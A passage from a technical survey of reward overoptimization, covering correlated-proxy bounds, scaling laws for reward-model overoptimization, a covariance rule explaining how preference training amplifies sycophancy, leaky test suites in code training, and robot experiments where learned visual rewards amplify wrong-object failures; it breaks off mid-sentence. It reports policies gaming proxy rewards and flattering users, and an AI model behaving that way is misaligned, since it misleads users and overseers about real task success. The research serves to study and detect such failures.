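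Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a related result for rewards that merely correlate with the true one. Let ρ be the correlation between learned and true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and let σ̂ and σ be the standard deviations of the two rewards there. If ρ is positive, then for any policy that visits only states and actions the base policy also visits,

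(gain in true reward) / σ ≥ (1/ρ) · [(gain in learned reward) / σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

where both gains are relative to the base policy and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions of states and actions. In the arm example ρ is 0.995. Treat each attempt as a single step and consider a policy that keeps d between 0 and 0.1 and leaves the speeds as they were in the data. Its χ² is 9, and the theorem guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.36. The actual gain is 0.45. For a policy at speed 40 the theorem guarantees nothing, because the recorded attempts never go there.

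Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward was the negative of total commute time, and the proxy was average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary driving. The cars trained on average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. With a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, it rose to −1,150. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp permanently, so a correlation measured on their driving can't show whether higher average speed still means shorter commutes when cars block the ramps.

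A guarantee that covers every policy is unrealistic. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a learned reward *unhackable* if raising it can never lower the true reward. Over all policies that may choose at random, this holds only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy visits each state and action, and when two linear functions point in different directions, some change in those frequencies always raises one and lowers the other.

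Stopping training early is another possible safeguard. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule that halts training before the learned and true rewards can start to conflict, given a limit on how much they differ. The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

### The rise and fall of true reward

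These theorems describe worst cases. The classic measurement of what actually happens is the experiment by Gao and colleagues with a large reward model as the judge (6 billion parameters) and smaller ones trained on its labels (3 million to 3 billion). They measured how far a policy had moved by s = √KL(π‖π₀), set the base policy's score to zero, and fitted one formula to each method:

- Best-of-n: R(s) = s(a − b·s)
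- Reinforcement learning: R(s) = s(a − b·log s)

R is the true reward, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. In the best-of-n formula, a sets the initial rise and b bends the curve down. The true reward peaks at a²/(4b) when s = a/(2b), and falls back to the base policy's level, zero, at twice that s, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at s = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Its slope is infinite at s = 0, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold near that point.

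The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when tested up to n = 60,000. It therefore predicted results beyond the data used to choose it.

Gao and colleagues think that b mostly reflects failures outside the reward model's training data, and their example is response length. If longer answers are always better in the data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher everywhere, and optimization extends answers past the point where length helps. In other experiments, they had seen policies give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Their explanation is the weight-times-range argument applied to text, but they offer it as an interpretation and did not isolate length in these runs.

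Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the true reward fell later and more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization pressure between methods.

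The study's main weakness is that it involved no people. A large model served as the judge, and it shared the GPT-3 architecture with the models trained to imitate it. Gao and colleagues warn that this similarity might keep the results from carrying over to human preferences. Any gap between the judge model and what people want would add to the gap they measured between the judge and its imitators.

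### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The true score also rises and then falls with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on scores from rubrics, written lists of grading criteria, and tested them on a different benchmark. On medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the training-style score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted those results well, but so did a simple quadratic in s, so the results don't specifically support the formula's logarithm.

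Gao and colleagues had found no neat formula for the effect of more data, but Aouad and colleagues fitted one, using a judge with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that optimization could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak gain by only about 40%. The trend held even when a third of the labels were wrong. The exact form is uncertain, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for their smallest reward model (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). Growth in proportion to the number of comparisons, or to its square root, fitted much worse.

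A reward model's accuracy is a rough guide to policy improvement in language models too. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. The share of the achievable improvement that a policy obtained had a correlation with the reward model's accuracy of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, and reward models of similar accuracy could give quite different results. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome better when the preferred response in each test pair came from near the top of the true ranking. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because PPO moves the policy further into the region of high reward.

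The curve does not always have the same shape. Scaling laws of this kind describe averages over particular setups, and in some of Wen and colleagues' best-of-n runs the true reward hardly fell. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can also improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. The quality of the reward model matters too. When Huang and colleagues ran best-of-8,192 on school mathematics problems with the small model Phi-3-Mini, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while a 7-billion-parameter one raised it by 13.1%.

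There is also no KL divergence below which optimization is safe in general. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and logged a divergence of only 0.007 after 45 of 476 steps. By then, accuracy on 84 held-out questions had dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33%, while the learned reward rose. This divergence may not be comparable with Gao and colleagues' figures, which cover whole responses, and 84 questions is a small sample. The decline was clearer at the end of training, when a test on 320 questions found 141 that the model had answered correctly before training and now got wrong, and only 4 that changed in the other direction. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

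## Which behaviours optimization makes more frequent

A policy can get worse even in situations covered by the reward model's training data. Some of the base policy's ordinary outputs are failures that score well, and optimization can make these more frequent. The exponential tilt and best-of-n only reweight outputs that the base policy can already produce, so we can calculate which behaviours will become more frequent if we know how often the base policy produces each output and how the reward model scores it.

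### The covariance rule

Let g(y) measure some behaviour in output y. It could be the length of a response, or it could be 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. For a fixed prompt, the tilt multiplies each output's base probability by w(y) = exp(r̂(y)/β) and divides by Z, which is the average of w under the base policy. Write E₀ for an average under the base policy and E_q for one under the tilted policy. Then

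E_q[g] = E₀[g·w] / Z

Since E₀[w] = Z, we can write the base policy's average E₀[g] as E₀[g]·E₀[w] / Z. Subtracting it gives

E_q[g] − E₀[g] = (E₀[g·w] − E₀[g]·E₀[w]) / Z = Cov₀(g, w) / Z

Shapira and colleagues prove this identity and use it to explain why language models often become more sycophantic, or more likely to endorse a user's false beliefs, after training on human preferences. Because Z is always positive, a behaviour becomes more frequent exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward under the base policy, whether it raises the reward itself or merely accompanies high rewards.

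For a behaviour that an output either shows or doesn't, let p be its share of the base policy's outputs. Let m₁ be the average of w over the outputs that show it and m₀ the average over the rest. The identity becomes

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero if the base policy always or never shows the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy hardly becomes more sycophantic if it assigns high probability to factual answers whatever the user believes. This holds under weak optimization pressure, but under strong pressure (m₁ − m₀)/Z can approach 1/p and cancel the small p. This is how the output in the earlier example could go from a base probability of 0.001 to 96%.

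### Weak and strong pressure

When 1/β is small, w is close to 1 + r̂/β and the change is close to Cov₀(g, r̂)/β. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the sign of the change then depends only on the *mean reward gap*, which is the average learned reward of outputs that show the behaviour minus the average for outputs that don't. A developer can estimate this gap from samples before training any policy.

Under stronger optimization pressure, the exponential gives increasing weight to the highest scores, and the mean gap can predict the wrong direction of change. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every output with the behaviour scores 1, while the others score 0 except for a rare few that score higher. If half the outputs show the behaviour and 1% of the other half score 2, the mean gap is 0.98 in favour of the behaviour. The behaviour's share rises from 50% to 83% at 1/β = 2, but then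 falls to 50% at 1/β = 4.6 and 3% at 1/β = 8 as the rare outputs that score 2 gain weight.

Conversely, a spurious feature may score badly on average, and so look safe in a developer's samples, while a few outputs that have it score above everything else. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds more generally that if a reward model's errors are among high-reward outputs, performance may look acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapses as the divergence grows.

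A second formula from Shapira and colleagues describes the path between the two extremes. As 1/β increases, the average of g changes at a rate equal to the covariance of g and r̂ under the current policy. An output's share therefore grows while its reward is above the policy's current average. That average rises during optimization, so a share that grows at first may shrink later.

### An example with three outcomes

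Suppose a base policy succeeds in 20% of its attempts, and the reward model scores each success 1.0. Another 10% of attempts fail but show a spurious feature, and these score 0.9. The other 70% are failures that score 0. This reward model ranks every success above every failure.

At 1/β = 2, the weights are e² = 7.39 for successes, e^1.8 = 6.05 for spurious failures and 1 for the rest. Multiplying by the base shares gives 1.48, 0.61 and 0.70, which add up to 2.78. The new shares are 53%, 22% and 25%, so successes and spurious failures both more than doubled. Spurious failures became more frequent despite scoring lower than successes because their reward of 0.9 is higher than the 0.22 average for everything else the base policy does.

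Now change one number, so that spurious failures score 1.1 instead of 0.9. The reward model still ranks 87.5% of success–failure pairs correctly.

| 1/β | Successes (spurious reward 0.9) | Spurious failures | Successes (spurious reward 1.1) | Spurious failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 22% | 48% | 29% |
| 4 | 71% | 24% | 55% | 41% |
| 10 | 84% | 16% | 42% | 58% |
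| 30 | 98% | 2% | 9% | 91% |

With a spurious reward of 0.9, spurious failures peak at about 24%, when the policy's average reward reaches 0.9, and further optimization eventually removes them. With a spurious reward of 1.1, successes peak at about 55%, when the average reward reaches 1.0, and then fall below where they started. This is overoptimization, and it can happen with only outputs that the base policy already produced in one attempt out of ten.

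The two cases look similar at 1/β = 2. Success has more than doubled in both, so a developer can't tell from a rising success rate whether a particular failure is also becoming more common, or whether it will later dominate. The next section describes how *CriticHack* (2026) tests the same rule on robots that act on the wrong object.

Gans (2026) gives a more general version in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splitting the learned reward into two parts, α·(true quality) + (1 − α)·(spurious feature). The weight in the tilt is then a product of two exponentials, one for each part. If the spurious feature is independent of quality among the base policy's outputs, the spurious feature's exponential has the same average at every level of quality, so average quality still rises, although the spurious feature also increases. Optimization can lower average quality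 only if the outputs highest in the spurious feature tend to be worse.

### The same rule for best-of-n

For best-of-n, let U(y) be the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score no higher than y. If there are no ties, y wins when the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability U(y)ⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n samples could be y. Best-of-n therefore multiplies y's base probability by n·U(y)ⁿ⁻¹, and the same subtraction as before gives

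change in the average of g = n · Cov₀(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

This version describes best-of-n exactly. Because only the ranking of the outputs matters, a spurious reward of 0.9 in the three-outcome example has the same effect as 0.5, and 1.1 has the same effect as 5. If spurious failures rank below successes, their share is 0.8ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ, which peaks at 17% around n = 4. If they rank above successes, the share of successes is 0.9ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ, which peaks at 42% at n = 5 and falls to 18% by n = 16.

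### A test on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models favour agreement with a false belief. In some prompts, the user asked a factual question, such as whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and added a mistaken hint: "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure.

For each prompt, 64 answers were generated under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and correct the user. Public reward models trained on human comparisons scored all 128. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers supporting the user had the higher average score. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for reward models with 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

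They next split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n on a different language model, which answered without either instruction. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The mean gap predicted the direction of change even though it was measured on another model's answers. The second model also became more sycophantic after PPO training, but this is weaker evidence because it compares a single pair of models over all prompts together.

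The 30 to 40% figure is uncertain. An answer written to support the user may also be warmer and more assertive, and reward models may score that style higher whether or not the answer agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. The even split between agreeing and correcting answers also does not measure p. If a base policy almost never endorses a particular false belief, a positive gap on that prompt has little effect under moderate optimization pressure.

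### How biased comparisons create the gap

A reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers can come only from comparisons in which a person chooses between one of each, which Shapira and colleagues call *mixed pairs*. If P is the probability that people prefer the agreeing answer in a mixed pair, the log-odds of that preference are log[P/(1 − P)]. When people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the number of comparisons is unlimited, the mean reward gap equals the average of these log-odds across mixed pairs.

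Suppose that whenever raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The log-odds are log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so every agreeing answer scores 0.41 above every correcting one. The tilt then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power 1/β. If the base policy agrees 20% of the time, the tilted policy agrees 27% of the time at 1/β = 1, 65% at 5 and 94% at 10. Strong optimization therefore makes the policy agree almost every time, even though the raters only mildly preferred agreement and the reward model learned their preferences perfectly.

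Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward, because rare but heavy losses count for more in log-odds. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10%, perhaps because they are dangerous, win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed pairs, but their average reward is 0.09 lower than that of corrections. The mean gap therefore predicts less agreement. This prediction fails once 1/β exceeds about 0.1, because the tilt makes the dangerous answers rarer while the other agreeing answers still outscore the corrections. At 1/β = 1, the dangerous answers are almost gone and the odds of agreement are 35% higher than in the base policy.

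Raters could favour agreement for at least two reasons. They may like an answer that seems supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may hold the same mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that a shared mistaken belief has the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters' independent errors average out over many comparisons, while a systematic shift in their judgements can persist into the learned reward and the policy. Nobody has yet measured how large this effect is in deployed systems.

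The log-odds and the reward gap match exactly only if preferences also fit the Bradley-Terry formula. When they don't, the two can have opposite signs. In one constructed example with four answers, the average log-odds is 0.32 in favour of agreement, but the best-fitting reward is 0.07 lower for agreement.

### From the ideal policy to actual training

The covariance rule assumes that training reaches the exact tilted policy for a fixed reward, and it treats each prompt separately. In a real network, an update on one prompt also changes the answers to other prompts.

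Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a version that drops the first assumption. For a single training step, let ω be an output's new probability divided by its old one. The algebra above then gives

change in the average of g = Cov(ω, g)

under the policy before the step, however imperfect the step was. This is the selection term of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The tilt is the special case ω = w/Z. The price of this generality is that ω is known only after the step, so the equation accounts for a change that has happened and does not forecast the next one.

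The experiment in the same paper shows that a behaviour can become more frequent even when the reward contains no error. The researchers trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Prompts included hints that another person had suggested one of the options, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every hint, including on a test where all the hints were wrong. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, did not.

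With four options, following a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, while following one that is right half the time earns twice as much reward. Hint-following therefore covaried with reward only when the hints were right half the time. The summed covariances matched the measured change to within 0.033 on average. Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 features of another model's internal activity during training on word problems. Features that had correlated with reward at the start mostly grew, but they levelled off after three to five steps while the model's accuracy kept improving. An initial correlation can thus indicate the direction of a change without indicating its size.

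The rule is simpler when the reward is always 0 or 1, as when a program passes or fails a set of tests. If a grader accepts a fraction a of some group of outputs, the group's average weight is 1 + a(exp(1/β) − 1). The sign of m₁ − m₀ is then the same at every pressure, and wrong answers become more frequent only if the grader accepts them more often than right ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for GRPO, and training runs on programming tasks with artificial grading errors reproduced it. In the paper's model, if the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, training eventually drives wrong answers to zero, and grading errors mainly slow this down.

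That optimistic result depends on errors being random, but a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time. Suppose half of a base policy's programs are wrong, and the tests accept every correct program and a fifth of the wrong ones. The tilt can reduce the share of wrong programs from 50% to 17%, but no further, because the remaining wrong programs score the same as correct ones.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on tasks with about three tests each, then used about 105 additional tests per task to look for wrong programs that had earned a reward. An audit of the 2,821 cases flagged in the main model confirmed about 48% as genuine bugs. Over 400 training steps, the rate of flagged cases stayed flat in two models and fell in the third, and the models had already produced the same wrong outputs before training.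 The tilt would give roughly this result when all accepted programs score 1, because it leaves the ratio of accepted wrong programs to accepted right ones unchanged. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

### Errors that are harmless, helpful or merely slow

Many reward errors don't make bad behaviour more frequent. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) classify reward errors by their effect on the true reward during training with policy gradient algorithms such as PPO and GRPO.

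| Error in the learned reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy can settle on the bad output |
| A bad output gets a middling score and is more common than the best one | Harmful: training can stall on it |
| An output gets a wrong score below the policy's starting average | Usually harmless, unless the output is really the best one |
| A very rare output gets a wrong score | Harmless if training is short enough |
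| A mediocre output gets too low a score and is more common than the best one | Can help: the policy moves straight to the best output |

The two entries about middling scores have no counterpart in the exact tilt. They come from the path that training takes. In the simplest version of the theory, each output has its own adjustable number, called a logit, which sets its probability. Policy gradient raises the logit at a rate of

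π(y) · (r̂(y) − the policy's current average reward)

The factor π(y) favours common outputs early in training. A mediocre output that is much more common than the best one grows first and raises the average reward, and the best output may become rarer. Once the policy produces almost nothing but the mediocre output, the gradient nearly vanishes. Shang and colleagues prove that this can delay learning the best output for arbitrarily long if that output is rare enough at the start. In a simulation where the best output earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, the policy stalled on the mediocre output. Changing the mediocre output's reward to −1 introduced a large error, but the policy then went directly to the best output.

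A spurious failure that scores below every success can therefore do more damage in practice than the three-outcome example suggests. It eventually disappears under the exact tilt, but it can slow policy gradient training if it starts out much more common than success.

The claim about rare outputs needs more caution. The proof covers a fixed amount of training, and for longer training it requires the outputs to be exponentially rarer. It is consistent with the earlier finding that best-of-n with a large n finds rare errors, but it gives little reassurance about long or intense optimization. The proofs also assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a neural network.

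An experiment with a real language model supports the result on stalling. Shang and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on instructions with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. A partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met, and a stricter reward gave 1 only if it met both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, it could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but it learned both with the stricter reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Neither reward was always better, since in some cases partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed.

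A reward model's ordinary test accuracy counts all ranking errors equally. Shang and colleagues changed the measure to ignore an error if the wrongly favoured output still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared both measures with the resulting gain in true reward. The new measure usually predicted the gain better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

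## Predicting amplification before training in robot experiments

Shapira and colleagues tested the covariance rule mainly on best-of-n. In *CriticHack* (October 2026), Jiaxuan Luo and colleagues tested it on robots trained with full reinforcement learning, and made most of their predictions before training. The failure they studied is easy to miss because the robots got better at their task while handling the wrong object more often.

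### Scoring a robot from camera images

The reward models in Tien and colleagues' study received exact positions and forces from a simulator. A robot in a kitchen rarely has such measurements. A *visual reward model* takes camera frames and a written instruction, and scores how well the robot followed the instruction. Most of the recent ones are vision-language models, which learn from images and text, that have been trained further on videos of robots.

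*CriticHack* mainly used two of them. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained *Robometer*, a model with 4 billion parameters, on more than a million videos, including many failed attempts. For each frame, it estimates the robot's progress and the probability that the task is complete. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained the *RoboReward* models to rate a whole attempt from 1 to 5. Because robot datasets contain few failures, they made artificial ones by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction.

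Researchers already knew that such models can be too generous. Liang and colleagues reported that RoboReward often gave its top score to a robot that picked up the wrong object, and that this reinforced the mistake during training. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three other visual reward models with human judgements of real robot videos. The models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on simple picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% on tool use, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three models gave high rewards. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found that vision-language models lean towards predicting success when the images are ambiguous.

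Errors like these often show up as soon as someone measures true success. In an assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. In *CriticHack*, however, true success rose along with the predicted reward.

### The drawer task

In the main task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot fails the task but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counts as a *wrong-object failure*. The simulator's record of joint positions, which the reward models never receive, determines the outcome.

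The robot's policy is a *diffusion policy*, a design from *Diffusion Policy* (2023). The network starts with random noise and removes it in several steps until a short sequence of arm movements remains. PPO requires the probability that the policy assigned to each action, which is difficult to compute for the whole denoising process. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) instead treats each denoising step as a decision with its own probability that is easy to compute, and Luo and colleagues used the same approach.

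Their main base policy had learned only from demonstrations. Each training run used 5,040 attempts, with Robometer's success probability at the last frame as the reward. Control runs used the same base policy, algorithm and number of attempts, but took their reward from the simulator's completion signal. This signal is the middle drawer's final opening as a fraction of 54 mm, capped at 1. The researchers evaluated every policy on the same 512 random seeds. The base policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

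| Reward during training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The recipe in the third row, which comes from Robometer's designers, penalizes the robot for every step, adds the progress estimate, and ends the attempt once the success probability passes 0.6. The control's rise of 1.6 points is within the margin of error, so only the learned rewards clearly increased wrong-object failures. Each of the five Robometer runs showed a clear increase on its own. With three more runs each, Robometer led to 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the completion signal. If the choice of reward made no difference, a gap that large would arise in about 2 of 10,000 random divisions of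 the runs.

The new wrong-object failures mostly replaced other kinds of failure. The researchers compared the same seeds before and after training in five Robometer runs from a second base policy on another cabinet layout. Of the attempts that had failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. This base policy had already had some training on learned rewards, so it gives a less clean test than the first one.

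The result carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies, without further training, on a Franka Research 3 arm in front of a matching cabinet, with 120 trials per condition. The base policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after completion training. The 14.2-point gap between the two rewards has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly certain but its size is not. The policy trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one, with a success rate of 17.5%. The success rate was 10.8% for the base policy and 20.0% after completion training, but neither increase over the base policy is statistically clear at this number of trials.

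### How an accurate average hides the error

Developers commonly test how well a reward model separates successes from failures. A standard measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5.

On the drawer base policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good. But between successes and wrong-object failures alone it was 0.539, barely better than guessing. Both numbers are possible because only 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-object failures. In the other 352, the robot mostly made little progress, and successes were easy to tell from those (0.914). The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

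(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Adding more easy failures to the test set would raise it further without improving the reward model. The second base policy gave a similar result. Across all attempts in that study, the AUROC was 0.813, but between successes and wrong-object failures it was 0.372, so Robometer usually scored attempts on the wrong drawer above successes. Of its 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 were wrong-object failures.

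Medical researchers call this problem *hidden stratification*. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) gives the example of a "lung cancer" label that covers several visually different kinds of tumour, and reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. The problem can get worse for a robot, because training may make the badly scored subset more common.

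This complicates a more reassuring result from Lee and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.83 across three simulated tasks between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the performance of the policy it trained. Accuracy can predict well how often a policy succeeds but still provide little information about what the policy does when it fails.

To find out why Robometer scored the wrong drawer so highly, Luo and colleagues kept the videos and changed the instruction. With "pick up the cup", nearly all scores fell to about 0.01, so the score does depend on the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while attempts that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer had learned to recognize drawer-opening but hardly used the part of the instruction that specified which drawer. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer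 slightly higher, even though its training data included videos with altered instructions. Luo and colleagues recommend training on examples in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

### What an outcome competes with

On the drawer task, the base policy's successes had an average Robometer score of 0.64, its wrong-object failures 0.61, and all its attempts together 0.32. Because wrong-object failures scored far above the overall average, the covariance rule predicts that they become more common along with successes under weak optimization pressure, as the spurious failures did in the earlier three-outcome example.

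The comparison with the overall average assumes that training can replace any kind of attempt with any other. Luo and colleagues argue more generally that an outcome becomes more common when it scores higher than the attempts the policy can replace with it. They tested this on a second task, in which the robot must place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, lies nearby.

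The base policy chose a cube mainly by its position. When the researchers swapped the cubes, it mostly reached for the same place and so stacked the other cube. Training that shifts the policy towards one position therefore replaces target stacks with decoy stacks, or the reverse, and the prediction depends on which kind of stack scores higher. With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube the robot had used.

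The researchers fixed a prediction for each of three arrangements before training:

- **Target in the first position, near-red decoy.** The preferred position holds the decoy, so they predicted amplification. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69%. The same training on true success eliminated them.
- **Target in the second position, near-red decoy.** The preferred position now holds the target, so they predicted no amplification. Decoy stacks fell from 18% to 0%.
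- **Target in the first position, with both decoy colours in training.** Blue decoy stacks scored very low. The policy makes much the same choice of position for both colours, and the combined scores favoured the first position, so the researchers again predicted no amplification. Decoy stacks fell from 18% to 0%.

The third arrangement was the most demanding test because the rule, if applied to each colour separately, would have predicted more near-red decoy stacks. Instead, they disappeared along with the blue ones. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52, compared with 0.34 for all attempts. Comparing these two averages, which worked for the drawers, would have wrongly predicted amplification. To choose the right comparison, a developer therefore has to know something about how the base policy makes its choices, which in this case took an analysis of 185 stacks.

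The rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Luo and colleagues reweighted the drawer base policy's attempts by the exponential tilt, with just enough pressure to match the reward gain from training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2, but the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. Training a whole network also creates new behaviour, which the tilt doesn't account for.

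The match was closer in a simpler setup, where the diffusion network stayed fixed and the policy only learned which of 24 noise sequences to feed into it. Across 26 settings, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. These predictions also used the reward gain measured after training, so they were not forecasts. Some runs showed ordinary overoptimization. In one drawer run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, because wrong-object failures had the highest scores and the policy concentrated on them.

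### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check with four steps:

1. Run the base policy once on the evaluation seeds.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with.

The check took 120 to 512 attempts in the researchers' studies, about a tenth or less of a single training run. A simulator can label the attempts automatically. On a physical robot, a person would have to watch the videos, which is practical for one pass but not for every attempt during training. When the researchers used Robometer to score videos of the base policy's trials on the real arm, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have flagged Robometer there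 too.

They compared its predictions with training results in nine studies. The last column gives the percentage of attempts that were wrong-object failures before and after training.

| Base policy and reward | Average score, wrong-object failures | Average score, competing attempts | Predicted amplification | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes (after training) | 14% → 25% |
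| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Second drawer policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes (after training) | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
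| Stacking, target first, both decoys | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions held. Flagged rewards produced more wrong-object failures than training on the true outcome, and unflagged rewards did not. The researchers made seven of the predictions before training. They made the two drawer predictions marked in the table afterwards, so those two show only that the rule fits results they already had.

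The perfect score over nine studies is limited evidence, because the studies cover only two tasks and three base policies, with three to eight training runs for each learned reward. The size of the score gap is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. Robometer's recipe had a gap of 0.07 and Robometer alone had a gap of 0.29, on different scales, but wrong-object failures grew by about 11 points with both.

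The check also covers only failures that someone has named in advance and that the base policy already makes. If a feeding robot's base policy never moved the spoon behind the patient's head, researchers would have no such attempts to label or score.

Optimizing more gently did not avoid the problem. With the second drawer policy, Luo and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the base policy at four points during training:

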